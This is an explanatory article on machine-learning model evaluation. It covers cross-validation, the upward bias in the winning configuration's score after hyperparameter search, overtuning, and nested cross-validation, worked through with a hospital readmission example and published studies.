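# Separating model selection from final testing, and how preprocessing leakage inflates performance estimates

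## What are training, validation and test data each for?

Predictive modeling uses past cases to predict the outcomes of new ones. An analyst fits candidate models to training data, compares them on validation data to choose one, and then uses test data to estimate how well the chosen model will do on new cases. The analyst must keep the test data out of all fitting and choosing. The online chapter *Learning Phases* cautions that textbooks use these terms inconsistently, so it is safer to go by what an analyst did with a set of cases than by its label.

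Suppose a hospital team has the records of 300 patients and wants to predict which patients will return within a month of discharge. The team tries 30 configurations, each a combination of a learning algorithm, its settings and a way of preparing the data. It scores each configuration by cross-validation, a method of repeatedly splitting the data that is explained below, and reports the accuracy of the best one, which is 80%.

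The 80% accuracy is the highest of thirty scores, all from the same 300 patients. Most readers will take it to mean that the model will classify about eighty of the next hundred patients correctly. Whether that prediction is reliable depends on how the team arrived at the score.

### Generalization error

What the reader wants to know is the model's generalization error, meaning its expected loss on new cases from the same source as its data. A loss function ℓ(y, ŷ) sets the penalty for predicting ŷ when the true outcome is y. In classification the usual loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. The generalization error is then the probability of a wrong prediction, and the accuracy is one minus that. Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, define it for a predictor f and a source D of cases (x, y) as

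e(f) = E[ℓ(y, f(x))], where (x, y) comes from D.

Nobody knows D, so nobody can compute e(f) directly. The analyst can, however, take m cases from D and average the model's loss over them. For a model fixed beforehand, two lines show that this average is an unbiased estimate:

E[(1/m) Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))] = (1/m) Σ E[ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))]

= (1/m) · m · e(f) = e(f).

The first line uses only the fact that the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. The second line also requires that each scoring case come from D and that f be fixed before the case arrives, so that the case is related to f just as any future patient would be. The model must therefore not depend on the cases that score it, and the rest of the subject depends on this condition. "Unbiased" means correct on average over many sets of scoring cases, but a single set can still give a figure that is well off.

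The simplest way to break the condition is to score a model on its own training data. A one-nearest-neighbor classifier gives each case the label of the most similar training case. When it is scored on its training data, the most similar case is the case itself, so it scores 100% even if the labels are random (provided no two cases are identical). Other methods have the same problem to a lesser degree. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (Lei, 2025) explains that noise in the training data influences both the fit and the score, so the training error is typically lower than the error on new data. The statistician Bradley Efron called this gap "optimism" in 1986, and the word now covers any amount by which an estimate overstates a model's performance. Lei traces the remedy, splitting the data, back to work by Larson in 1931.

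A model can also depend on data in much weaker ways than being fitted to it. According to *Estimating the risk with a test sample*, a valid estimate needs data left aside during "the whole training procedure, including the tuning of hyperparameters".

### Parameters, hyperparameters and the single split

A learning algorithm uses the training data to set a model's parameters, such as the weights in a linear regression. The analyst has to supply the hyperparameters, which are settings of the algorithm itself. Examples in Raschka (2018), *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, are the maximum depth of a decision tree and the strength of the penalty on large weights in a logistic regression. Since the algorithm does not learn these values while it fits the model, the analyst has to try several and compare the results on separate data, called validation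 data.

If the analyst has no models or settings to choose between, splitting the data into two parts is enough. The analyst randomly assigns, say, two thirds of the cases to training and the rest to testing, fits the model on the training cases, and compares its predictions for the test cases with the true labels. The analyst can then refit the model on all the cases, since more data usually give a better model. This leaves no cases for testing the refitted model, but the earlier estimate probably slightly understates its performance.

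Choosing among 30 configurations requires splitting the data into three parts. The hospital team could train each configuration on 180 patients, score all 30 on another 60 (the validation set), pick the best, and score that model once on the last 60 (the test set). The choice of model depends on the validation patients but not on the test patients, so the condition holds for the test patients.

But dividing 300 patients this way leaves few in each part. Raschka shows the trade-off between training and test size on the Iris data, 150 flowers of three species, with a classifier that takes a vote among the three nearest neighbors. Over 50 random splits into equal halves, the average accuracy was 95%. Over 50 splits with 90% of the flowers in training, it was 96%, perhaps because the classifier had more to learn from, but with only 15 test flowers each time, the scores varied more from split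 to split. Random splitting can also change the class proportions. One split of the same data gave a test set with 12, 22 and 16 flowers of the three species, though the full data have 50 of each. Stratified splitting prevents this by keeping the class proportions the same in every part.

### Cross-validation step by step

Cross-validation makes better use of few cases by letting each of them serve in both training and scoring, though never in the same turn. With k = 10 folds and 300 patients, the team proceeds as follows for each configuration:

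1. Divide the patients at random into ten folds of 30.
2. Set one fold aside and train the configuration on the other 270 patients.
3. Predict the outcomes of the 30 patients in the fold and record the average loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every fold has had its turn.
5. Average the ten results.

Thirty configurations therefore require 300 fits. The team would then normally refit the best-performing configuration on all 300 patients. If k equals the number of patients, each fold holds one patient, and the method is called leave-one-out cross-validation.

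For a configuration fixed beforehand, the condition holds in every turn, because none of the 30 scoring patients was used in the fit. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (Arlot and Celisse, 2009) shows that the expected cross-validation score therefore equals the expected error of a model trained on 270 patients rather than 300. This makes the estimate slightly pessimistic for most algorithms.

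A cross-validation score could be read as an estimate of the error of the one model that the team fitted to its 300 patients, or of the average error of all the models that the same training procedure would produce from other samples of 300. *Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2021) proves that, for ordinary linear regression, the score estimates the average better. Under the standard assumptions of linear regression, and for given values of the features, the score is statistically independent of the fitted model's error. This may matter more to a clinician who wants to deploy one particular model than to a researcher comparing training procedures.

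### Ranking and reporting

The hospital team asked two things of its cross-validation scores: which of the 30 configurations is best, and how good the best one is. Ranking needs only the right order. Arlot and Celisse put the requirement for two candidates A and B as an equality of signs:

sign(score(A) − score(B)) = sign(e(A) − e(B)),

where the scores are estimated errors. Reporting needs the right level, which is a different demand. Raschka gives the example of three models with estimated accuracies of 75%, 70% and 65%. Take ten points off each and the order is unchanged, so the analyst still picks the right model, but the 65% that now stands beside the winner would be a poor forecast.

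Cross-validation can rank models correctly even when it estimates their error badly. Wager (2019), in *Cross-Validation, Risk Estimation, and Model Selection*, simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,600 cases each and fitted two methods that combine many decision trees, a regression forest and gradient boosting. The forests were noticeably more accurate on new data, but the two methods' cross-validation errors had almost the same distribution over the 1,000 runs. When Wager subtracted one error from the other within each run, the forest's error was consistently lower. Most of the variation in the errors comes from noise in the outcomes that no model could have predicted. That noise is the same for both methods on the same cases, so it cancels in the subtraction.

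Wager proves this result only for methods whose errors shrink at certain rates as data accumulate, and only when one method is clearly better than the other. Lei points to results from 1993 showing that the usual forms of cross-validation don't settle on the true model in simple linear regression, however much data there is, because a constant chance remains of preferring a model that is slightly too large. This mistake has little effect on prediction, since the two models perform almost equally well, but it is more of a concern for an analyst who wants to know which variables matter.

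The best method for estimating error is not always the best for selecting a model. Arlot and Celisse cite a 1992 experiment by Breiman and Spector in which leave-one-out cross-validation gave the best estimates of error, but 10-fold cross-validation was more accurate for selecting models.

The 80% in the hospital's report is a biased estimate of the winning model's performance, because the team used the same patients to score the configurations and pick the winner. If all 30 configurations had exactly the same generalization error, their scores would still differ by chance, and the team would still report the highest. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) notes this bias and adds that a search uses validation error mainly to rank configurations, for which its absolute value does not matter. Statisticians knew of the bias early. By Arlot and Celisse's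 account, cross-validation began purely as a way to estimate error, and the idea of choosing models with it came up only in 1973 and 1974. Mervyn Stone, the first to study leave-one-out for choosing models, already proposed a second layer of cross-validation around the choice, now called nested cross-validation.

### Accuracy, AUC and the margin of error

Accuracy can mislead when one outcome is rare. If only 60 of the 300 patients returned, a rule that predicts "no return" for everybody would also score 80%. Many studies therefore report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one. Pairing each of the 60 patients who returned with each of the 240 who did not gives 14,400 pairs, and the AUC is the share in the right order, with ties counting half. An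 AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, which is what the "no return" rule would get. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can have a high AUC and still give probabilities that are far too high or too low.

In an example from the textbook chapter *Resampling*, a logistic regression on 38,809 profiles from the dating site OkCupid had an average AUC of 0.839 in 10-fold cross-validation. The AUC ranged from 0.83 to 0.854 across folds, even though each fold had about 3,880 profiles.

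For an accuracy, a simple formula gives the size of such chance variation. If a fixed model has accuracy p on n independent test cases, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For a model with 80% accuracy on 500 test cases, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points, and an approximate 95% interval runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. With 60 test patients, the standard error is 5.2 points, which is too large to distinguish a model with 80% accuracy from one with 75%.

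The usual formula gives too small a margin of error for cross-validation. Each observation is used for both training and scoring, so the errors in different folds are correlated, and the formula doesn't account for this. Bates and colleagues simulated a difficult setting with 90 observations and 1,000 features. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and they would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended rate.

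### Independent draws from one source

All of this assumes that the cases are independent draws from one source. A score from one hospital's patients estimates performance on other patients at that hospital, and it may not hold at another hospital or in a later decade. If some patients have several records, the analyst should keep each patient's records in the same fold, or records of the same person will end up in both training and scoring. If the data are ordered in time and the model is meant to predict the future, the analyst should split by date, with the training cases before the scoring cases.

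Even if the patients were independent, the hospital team could get too high a score in three ways. It could report the winner's validation score, as it did, which is biased upward because the winner was picked for having the highest of thirty scores. It could fit part of the preprocessing, such as feature selection, on all 300 patients before dividing them into folds, so that the model depends on patients later used to score it. Or it could reuse the same test set many times and let each score guide the next attempt. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) discusses the larger-scale worry that whole research fields overfit to their public benchmarks.

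## Why does the winning model's cross-validation score overstate its performance?

A model's cross-validation score is its true performance plus noise. The noise comes from which cases are in the sample and how they were split into folds. An analyst who picks the highest of many scores tends to pick a model with favorable noise, which will not carry over to new cases.

Let μⱼ be the true accuracy of configuration j and εⱼ the noise in its score:

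sⱼ = μⱼ + εⱼ, where E[εⱼ] = 0.

Each score is then correct on average (leaving aside the slight pessimism that comes from training on fewer cases). Call the configuration with the highest score w. For this winner,

E[s_w] = E[max sⱼ] ≥ max μⱼ ≥ E[μ_w].

The first inequality holds because the highest score is never below the score of the truly best configuration, which averages max μⱼ. The second holds because the winner's true performance cannot exceed max μⱼ. The difference between E[s_w] and E[μ_w] is the selection bias. It disappears only if a truly best configuration gets the top score in every sample.

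### Thirty equally good configurations

Suppose an analyst scores 30 configurations on 500 cases, and all of them are truly 80% accurate. By the formula given earlier, the standard error σ of each score is 1.79 percentage points. If the noise is roughly normal and independent from one configuration to the next, the winner's score exceeds 80% by σ·m(K) on average, where m(K) is the expected value of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives an exact integral, which for the largest draw reduces to

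m(K) = K ∫ x Φ(x)^(K−1) φ(x) dx.

Here φ(x) is the density of one draw at x, Φ(x)^(K−1) is the probability that the other K−1 draws all fall below x, and the factor K appears because any of the draws could be the largest. A table from the University of Washington lists m(2) = 0.564 and m(10) = 1.539. For 30 draws the integral is 2.04.

The expected excess is therefore about 1.79 × 2.04 ≈ 3.65 points under the normal approximation, or 3.6 points when calculated with whole numbers of correct predictions. The winner's expected cross-validation score is about 83.6%, although no configuration has a true accuracy above 80%.

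The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of configurations and cases. Each entry is the expected difference, in percentage points, between the winner's cross-validation score and its true accuracy, assuming that every configuration has a true accuracy of 80% and that the noise in their scores is independent.

| Configurations | 300 cases | 500 cases | 5,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
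| 2 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 30 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 5.6 | 1.8 |

The excess grows slowly with the number of configurations. A short argument gives an upper limit. For any t > 0,

exp(t·m(K)) ≤ E[exp(t·max Zⱼ)] ≤ Σ E[exp(t·Zⱼ)] = K·exp(t²/2),

where the Zⱼ are the K standard normal draws. Taking logarithms and setting t = √(2 ln K) yields m(K) ≤ √(2 ln K). Going from 30 configurations to 1,000 thus raises the excess by only about half. The number of cases matters more, because the standard error shrinks with its square root: four times as many cases halve the excess.

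Independent noise is a pessimistic assumption. The analyst scores all the configurations on the same cases, and some cases are hard for every one of them. If every pair of scores has the same correlation ρ, the noise can be written as

εⱼ = σ(√ρ · U + √(1−ρ) · Vⱼ),

with U and all the Vⱼ independent standard normal draws. U moves all 30 scores up or down together, so it has no influence on which one wins, and it averages zero. Selection can only exploit the Vⱼ, and the excess becomes σ√(1−ρ)·m(K). At ρ = 0.8 the factor √(1−ρ) is 0.447, and the excess falls from 3.6 to 1.6 points. For two classifiers with 80% accuracy, a correlation of 0.8 means that 84% of the cases that one gets wrong, the other gets wrong as well. Under independence it would be 20%.

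The hospital team, with 30 configurations and 300 patients, can use this to make a rough correction. If its configurations were all equally good, a winning score of 80% would suggest a true accuracy of about 75% if the noise in the scores were independent, or about 78% if it were correlated at ρ = 0.8.

Real configurations are seldom all equally good, and true differences reduce the bias. With two configurations, independent noise and a true difference of δ, the winner's expected excess over its own true accuracy is

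σ√2 · φ(δ/(σ√2)).

On 500 cases, this gives a bias of 1.0 point when δ = 0 and 0.14 points when one configuration is truly 5 points better, because the better one is then nearly always selected. The bias is therefore largest when many candidates are almost equally good, which is also when the choice among them matters least. A search that concentrates on a good region of settings produces many such candidates.

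### Bias and variance of a selection criterion

So far the only damage is a misleading number. Noise can also lead the analyst to the wrong model, and how often it does so depends on the kind of error in the scores. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, analyze this for any selection criterion, meaning any quantity that an analyst optimizes in order to choose a model. Cross-validation error is one example. Let G(θ) be the true error of a model with hyperparameters θ, and g(θ; D) the criterion's value on a data sample D. Over repeated samples, the criterion's expected squared error splits into two parts:

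E[(g − G)²] = (E[g] − G)² + E[(g − E[g])²].

The first part is the squared bias, which measures how far the criterion is off on average. The second is the variance, which measures how much it moves from sample to sample. (To derive the split, write g − G as (g − E[g]) + (E[g] − G) and square it. The cross term averages zero.)

For choosing a model, low variance in the selection criterion matters at least as much as unbiasedness. Textbooks often recommend leave-one-out cross-validation because it is almost unbiased, but Cawley and Talbot argue that this guarantees little. The average of an unbiased criterion over many samples is lowest at the best hyperparameters, but the analyst has only one sample, and on that sample a noisy criterion can be lowest far from them. A bias that is the same for all settings doesn't change their ranking, and neither does noise that all settings share, like U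 above.

Cawley and Talbot show the effect with kernel ridge regression, which classifies a case by its similarity to the training cases. Its basic form has two hyperparameters, which set the strength of the penalty on complex models and how fast similarity fades with distance. They trained it once on 256 artificial cases for each point on a grid of settings, then scored the grid on 100 validation sets of 64 cases. Averaged over the 100 sets, the validation error was very close to the true error at every setting, as expected of an unbiased criterion. But the best-scoring setting varied widely from one set to another, and some of the resulting models severely underfitted or overfitted the training data. With validation sets of 256 cases, the chosen settings clustered much more tightly around the true optimum, and many of those that missed it lay in a broad region where the true error was still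 low.

### A search that goes on too long

In another experiment, Cawley and Talbot tracked the true error during a search. They again used artificial data, with two features and two overlapping classes, so even the best possible rule has an error of about 12.4%. The classifier was a more flexible version of kernel ridge regression, with a separate scale for each feature. When they trained it on 4,096 cases and tuned it to minimize the true error, it reached 12.5%, so this type of model suited the problem well.

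Cawley and Talbot then drew 1,000 samples of only 64 cases each. On every sample, an optimizer adjusted the hyperparameters to reduce the mean squared error in four-fold cross-validation. Averaged over the 1,000 samples, the cross-validation error fell throughout the search. The true error also fell at first, but after about 30 to 40 steps it began to rise slowly, because the optimizer was now fitting the hyperparameters to chance features of the 64 cases. In a single sample that they plot separately, the rise was substantial. The pattern is the same as in ordinary overfitting, where training error keeps falling while error on new data rises, but here it comes from the choice of hyperparameters.

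Cawley and Talbot also looked for the effect in 13 standard data sets by comparing the flexible classifier with the basic one. Since the basic version is a special case of the flexible one, the best flexible model must be at least as good. Yet the flexible version had a significantly lower test error on only one data set, and the basic version did better on most of the others. On a heart disease data set with 170 training cases, the flexible version had the better average leave-one-out score but a test error of 22.8%, against 16.7% for the basic version. Gaussian process classifiers, which they tuned by a Bayesian criterion without cross-validation, often showed the same pattern.

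This is good evidence that more hyperparameters give a search more room to fit noise, but weaker evidence that long searches end up worse than short ones on real data, because it compares only the final models of two different searches. Schneider and colleagues make this point about the study and went on to examine the records of real searches.

### Overtuning and meta-overfitting

The winner's score can be too high, and the winner can be worse than a configuration the search had already found. Schneider and colleagues give each of these harms its own measure. At any point in a search, the incumbent is the configuration with the lowest validation error so far. Write λ*(t) for the incumbent after t evaluations, val for validation error and test for the true error. They define

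meta-overfitting = test(λ*(t)) − val(λ*(t)),

overtuning = test(λ*(t)) − min test(λ*(t′)), with the minimum over all t′ ≤ t.

Suppose a search has three successive incumbents with validation errors of 25%, 20% and 18%, and true errors of 26%, 22% and 24%. At the end, meta-overfitting is 24 − 18 = 6 percentage points, the amount by which the final validation error understates the true error. Overtuning is 24 − 22 = 2 points, the increase in true error from the second incumbent to the third.

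Meta-overfitting can occur without overtuning. If two successive incumbents have validation errors of 30% and 20% but true errors of 40% and 35%, the final score is 15 points too good, but the search still chose the better model. Overtuning cannot occur without meta-overfitting at some point in the search, because if every incumbent's validation error equaled its true error, each new incumbent would be at least as good as the last.

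To compare searches on different problems, Schneider and colleagues divide overtuning by the largest true improvement of any incumbent over the first configuration. In the example, this relative overtuning is 2/(26 − 22) = 0.5, so the search lost half of what it had gained. A value of 1 means it lost the entire gain, and a value above 1, which they call severe, means the final model is worse than the first.

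They computed this for seven public collections of hyperparameter searches, nearly all on tabular data or with neural networks, and all using random search or fixed grids. About 60% of the runs showed no overtuning and 70% had overtuning below 0.1, but about 10% had severe overtuning. One collection, of searches over small neural networks for regression, had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the runs were affected, over 15% of them severely.

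These percentages exclude 38.5% of all runs. Relative overtuning is unstable when the improvement in the denominator is close to zero, so Schneider and colleagues excluded every run whose true performance never rose by at least 0.001 over the first configuration. This could raise or lower the percentages. Many of the excluded runs presumably had nothing to gain or lose, and including them would lower the share of severe cases. But the rule also excludes runs whose first configuration was better than every later incumbent, even if they ended far below their starting point. The measure can also make small losses look large, because a run that gained 0.002 in accuracy and then lost 0.003 counts as severe.

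To study the causes, they analyzed a collection of 14,400 random searches in which the experimenters had varied the conditions systematically. Each search tried 500 configurations, and the collection covered ten data sets with two classes. They modeled the odds of overtuning, meaning the probability that it occurs divided by the probability that it doesn't. Compared with a single validation set, five-fold cross-validation lowered the odds by about 25%, and repeating it five times lowered them by 38%. Having 5,000 cases instead of 500 lowered them by 47%. The learning algorithm mattered even more. The odds for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, were about five times those for a penalized linear model. Longer searches also raised the odds, though the effect leveled off.

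The odds of overtuning were about twice as high for searches that optimized AUC as for searches that optimized accuracy, but when overtuning did occur, its relative size was largest for accuracy. A plausible reason is that accuracy counts only right and wrong predictions, so a few borderline cases can change the ranking. The relative size was smallest for log loss, which penalizes a model more the less probability it gave to the true outcome. Across the other collections, problems with more than two classes were generally less prone to overtuning than problems with two. Schneider and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and their model does not account for interactions, such as cross-validation helping more when data are scarce.

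### Picking a winner and adapting to the scores

Random search chooses configurations without regard to earlier scores, so it can overfit the validation data only by picking the winner. Other optimizers use earlier scores to choose what to try next. The most common, Bayesian optimization, does this by fitting a statistical model of how the score depends on the hyperparameters. If noise has raised the scores in some region of the hyperparameter space, the optimizer will try more configurations there.

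Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn, in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), separated the two effects. They ran both kinds of search 100 times on each of 64 data sets, with 250 configurations per run, and scored every configuration on validation data and on a test set that the search never used. For each step, they averaged the gap between validation and test performance over all the configurations proposed at that step, so picking a winner cannot affect the average. The average gap should stay near zero for random search, and a steady rise under Bayesian optimization is a sign that the optimizer is adapting to the validation data.

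On the census data set *adult*, the gap stayed near zero for random search but rose steadily for Bayesian optimization. By the last steps it reached about 0.8 points of accuracy with a single validation set of 500 cases, and 0.5 points with 10-fold cross-validation. The gap for the selected configuration, which includes the effect of picking the winner, was 2.2 points with the single set and 1.3 with cross-validation. Most of the optimism therefore came from selection, but a substantial share came from adaptation. After a strict correction for multiple testing, the rise was significant in 25 of 29 two-class data sets and 16 of 19 with more classes, but in only 3 of 16 regression data sets.

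Across all the two-class data sets, the model that Bayesian optimization selected was on average 3.3 points more accurate on a single validation set than on the test set. For data sets with more than two classes, the average gap was 2.9 points. The median was 2.3 in both groups, so a minority of data sets with large gaps pulled the averages up. Schröder and colleagues had the resources to run 10-fold cross-validation on only four data sets, where the average gap was 1.8 points.

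More validation data reduce the noise that inflates the winner's score, but they are less effective against the overfitting that arises when a search uses earlier scores to decide what to try next. On *adult*, with 100 validation cases, the winners of Bayesian optimization were 1.1 times as overfitted as those of random search. With 5,000 cases they were 3.3 times as overfitted, mainly because random search now overfitted so little. In both cases, Bayesian optimization still found models that performed better on the test set. Schneider and colleagues found a similar result with two Bayesian optimizers. Both overtuned slightly more often than random search, but less severely when they did, and one selected significantly better models.

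### Remedies within the search

The most dependable remedy is to make each score less noisy. A validation set with a fraction α of the cases gives a score with about 1/α times the variance of full cross-validation, which scores every case once. With α = 0.2, that is five times the variance, or 2.2 times the standard error. Repeating cross-validation with new folds removes some of the remaining noise, the part due to how the cases were divided. Both methods take more computing time. For 500 configurations, a single validation set takes 500 fits, five-fold cross-validation 2,500, and five repetitions of it 12,500. Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024) found in *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* that the schemes requiring more computation generally led to better final models.

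Analysts normally use the same split for every configuration to make the comparison fair. Nagler and colleagues instead propose drawing a new random split for each one, which requires no extra computation. With validation sets of 20% of the cases, any two configurations then share only about a fifth of their validation cases, and the correlation between their scores falls to about a fifth of what it was with a shared split.

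The calculation for 30 equal configurations implies that using a fresh split for each configuration should make the winner's score a worse estimate of its performance. If ρ drops from 0.8 to 0.16, the factor √(1−ρ) rises from 0.45 to 0.92 and the selection bias doubles. The choice of model can still improve. With a fixed split, configurations with similar hyperparameters share most of their noise, so one unlucky split can lower the scores of the whole region around the best settings. With fresh splits, some configurations in that region will probably get a fair or lucky score, and any of them is a good choice. Nagler and colleagues compare this to hedging. Their theory and simulations indicate that reshuffling helps when many settings perform almost equally well and the shared noise is weak. When the noise is strongly shared, a fixed split shifts all the scores together and barely changes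 the ranking, so reshuffling only makes the ranking less reliable.

In their experiments with AUC, on data sets of 500 to 5,000 cases, reshuffling a single validation split produced final models about as good as those from standard five-fold cross-validation, with a fifth of the fits. Reshuffling made little difference to cross-validation itself, which scores every case once regardless of how the folds are drawn. With log loss and small samples, it usually made results worse. The reanalysis by Schneider and colleagues confirms that reshuffling can help or hurt. For single splits and AUC, it cut the odds of overtuning by about 23% and led to better models, although meta-overfitting grew by more than 0.05 on the AUC scale. Across all metrics and schemes combined, reshuffling made overtuning slightly more common.

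An analyst could respond to Cawley and Talbot's rising curve by stopping the search early, but cannot see the true error and has to guess when it starts to rise. In 2022, Makarova and colleagues proposed stopping Bayesian optimization when the largest plausible improvement is smaller than the estimated noise in the best configuration's cross-validation score. When Schneider and colleagues tried this rule with five-fold cross-validation, it reduced overtuning, but the final model was worse on test data than without early stopping nearly as often as it was better, and in most runs the difference was tiny. Some searches stopped before finding a better configuration. The rule also requires an estimate of the noise in a cross-validation score, and no unbiased estimator of that noise exists.

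Other remedies change how the analyst chooses a model. One is to set aside extra data for picking among the finalists. In 2018, Lévesque tested this with support vector machines (a type of classifier) on 118 data sets and found that it made the final models worse, because it left fewer cases for the search. Cawley and Talbot suggest tuning fewer hyperparameters, or averaging over several settings instead of choosing one. For very small data sets, they would avoid selection altogether and use a Bayesian method that averages over all plausible hyperparameter values.

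No remedy suits every search. Schröder, working with members of both research groups, presented preliminary results of a large comparison at the May 2026 workshop of COSEAL (2026), a network of researchers who study automatic algorithm selection. Some remedies worked where overtuning is worst, with little data or a single validation set, but sometimes led to worse models where there was little overtuning to begin with.

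Even if a remedy such as reshuffling improves the choice of model, the winner's score was still used to select it, and reshuffling inflates that score further. An unbiased estimate has to come from cases that were not used in the search. Witting, Yan and Viering (2026) followed this rule in *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations*, which compared search methods on a public benchmark. They guided each search with validation scores alone and evaluated the selected configuration on separate test folds, citing the adaptive overfitting that Schröder and colleagues had measured.

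## How does nested cross-validation keep selection out of the estimate, and when is it worth the cost?

Nested cross-validation applies cross-validation to the entire model search. The analyst repeats the search several times, each time leaving out a different part of the data, and scores the selected model on that part. Each score therefore comes from cases that did not influence the choice of model, and all the data can still be used to build the final model.

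### The two loops

Suppose the hospital team, with its 300 patients and 30 configurations, uses five outer and five inner folds. It proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the 300 patients at random into five outer folds of 60.
2. Set one outer fold aside. The other 240 patients form the outer training set.
3. Divide the outer training set into five inner folds of 48, and score all 30 configurations by cross-validation on these folds.
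4. Refit the configuration with the best inner score on all 240 patients.
5. Score this model on the 60 patients in the outer fold.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until every outer fold has had its turn, and average the five outer scores.
7. Run the search once more on all 300 patients, with ordinary five-fold cross-validation, and refit the winner. This is the model to use.

Step 3 takes 30 × 5 = 150 fits, so the five rounds take 750. The outer refits add 5, the final search another 150, and the last refit 1, which makes 906. Without nesting, the team would carry out only step 7, with 151 fits. For K configurations, a inner folds and b outer folds, the total is

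(b + 1)(aK + 1),

because one search with its refit takes aK + 1 fits and the team runs it b + 1 times. Five outer folds therefore make the work about six times as long. Steps 1 to 6 have no effect on the final model. They only provide an estimate of how well it will do.

The inner scores are as optimistic as those of any other search, but the team uses them only to rank configurations and then discards them. Write A for the whole search, which takes a data set and returns a fitted model, and D₋ₖ for the data without outer fold k. The nested estimate of the error is

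(1/n) Σₖ Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, A(D₋ₖ)(xᵢ)), where i runs over the cases in fold k.

This is the ordinary cross-validation formula with a whole search in place of a single fit. The model A(D₋ₖ) doesn't depend on the cases in fold k, so the condition for an unbiased estimate holds. On average, the estimate equals the error of a model from a search on 240 patients. The final search uses all 300, so the estimate is usually slightly pessimistic.

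The argument holds only if A includes every choice the team based on the data. If the team looked at results for all 300 patients and dropped a few weak algorithms before starting nested cross-validation, that choice lies outside the loops and can still inflate the outer score.

### A score for the search, not for one model

The five outer rounds may select five different configurations, because each search runs on a different set of patients. *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (Wainer and Cawley, 2021) points out that nested cross-validation therefore doesn't produce a single best set of hyperparameters. The usual solution is to run an ordinary search on all the data, as in step 7. The outer score describes the search procedure, so it applies to the final model, which the same procedure produced. *Diagnostic and prognostic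 prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* explains ordinary leave-one-out cross-validation the same way. The n models are built only to estimate the error, and the model to publish and use is the one built on all n samples.

Different rounds can choose different configurations without anything having gone wrong. If many configurations are about equally good, chance decides which one is chosen, and the choice hardly matters. It is more worrying if the outer scores also vary widely, because the result of the search may then depend heavily on which patients were in the sample. With 60 patients per outer fold, however, accuracies will differ by several points through chance alone.

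The team could still inflate the estimate by deploying the configuration from whichever of the five rounds had the highest outer score and reporting that score. A less obvious version of this mistake is to run nested cross-validation separately for each of 12 algorithms and report the best score. Nesting removes the optimism from tuning each algorithm, but not from choosing among the 12 by their outer scores. If all 12 were truly 80% accurate and their scores on the 300 patients had a correlation of 0.8, the best score would be about 1.7 points too high on average. The team can avoid this by treating the algorithm as one more setting and choosing it in the inner loop.

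### Nested cross-validation or one test set?

The team could instead set aside 60 patients as a test set and run a single search on the other 240. This takes 151 fits and tests the exact model that the search produced. But an accuracy measured on 60 patients has a standard error of about 5 points. Nested cross-validation scores all 300 patients, which would reduce the standard error to 2.3 points if the errors were independent. They are not quite independent, so the real gain is smaller. In simulations by Bates and colleagues, intervals from a test set with 20% of the cases were typically about 2.2 times as wide as the usual cross-validation intervals, though the cross-validation intervals were too narrow.

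With plenty of data, a held-out test set is a better choice than nested cross-validation. On 10,000 test cases, the standard error of an 80% accuracy is 0.4 percentage points, so an outer loop would increase computing time and barely improve the estimate.

A test set is also easier to protect. The team can give it to a colleague, or collect it at another hospital or in a later year. In nested cross-validation the team keeps all the data, so it can look at the outer score, add configurations and start again. After several rounds, the team has used the outer score to guide its search, so the score is no longer a clean estimate. The team should settle the list of configurations before it runs the outer loop.

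### Tuned classifiers on data without signal

Data with no relation between features and labels are a good test of an evaluation method because the true error is known. With two equally common classes, it is 50% for every classifier. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, generated at least 1,000 such data sets, each with 40 samples, 20 per class, and 6,000 features simulating gene activity measurements.

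Varma and Simon tuned two classifiers on these data. The first, shrunken centroids, moves each class's average profile toward the overall average, then assigns a sample to the class with the most similar profile. Its one hyperparameter sets how far the averages move, and Varma and Simon chose it by 10-fold cross-validation. The second was a support vector machine, whose two hyperparameters they tuned by leave-one-out cross-validation. It used only the three features that best separated the classes, but they selected these again for every training set, so the feature selection didn't leak. They then measured each tuned classifier's true error on 20,000 new samples.

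The cross-validation error of the winning settings averaged 37.8% for shrunken centroids and 41.7% for the support vector machine, while the true error was 50% for both. For each classifier, the estimate was more than 20 points too low in over a fifth of the data sets. Shrunken centroids appeared to have an error below 30% in 18.5% of the data sets. For the support vector machine, this share is given as 38% in the paper's abstract but 22.2% in its results table.

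Varma and Simon then added an outer leave-one-out loop, which removed the large optimistic bias but made the estimates somewhat pessimistic. For shrunken centroids on data without signal, the nested error estimate averaged 54.2%, against a true error of 50.0%. For the support vector machine on data in which 10 of the 6,000 features differed between the classes, the nested estimate was 35.3%, against a true error of 32.0%.

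They attribute the pessimism to training on 39 samples instead of 40. That may explain part of the gap for the support vector machine, but it can't explain the 54.2%, because without signal the true error is 50% however many samples are used for training. The leave-one-out loop is a more likely cause. Holding out one sample from a balanced data set of 40 leaves 19 samples of its class and 20 of the other, so a classifier that leans even slightly toward the larger class will tend to misclassify the held-out sample. Outer folds with equal numbers from both classes avoid this problem.

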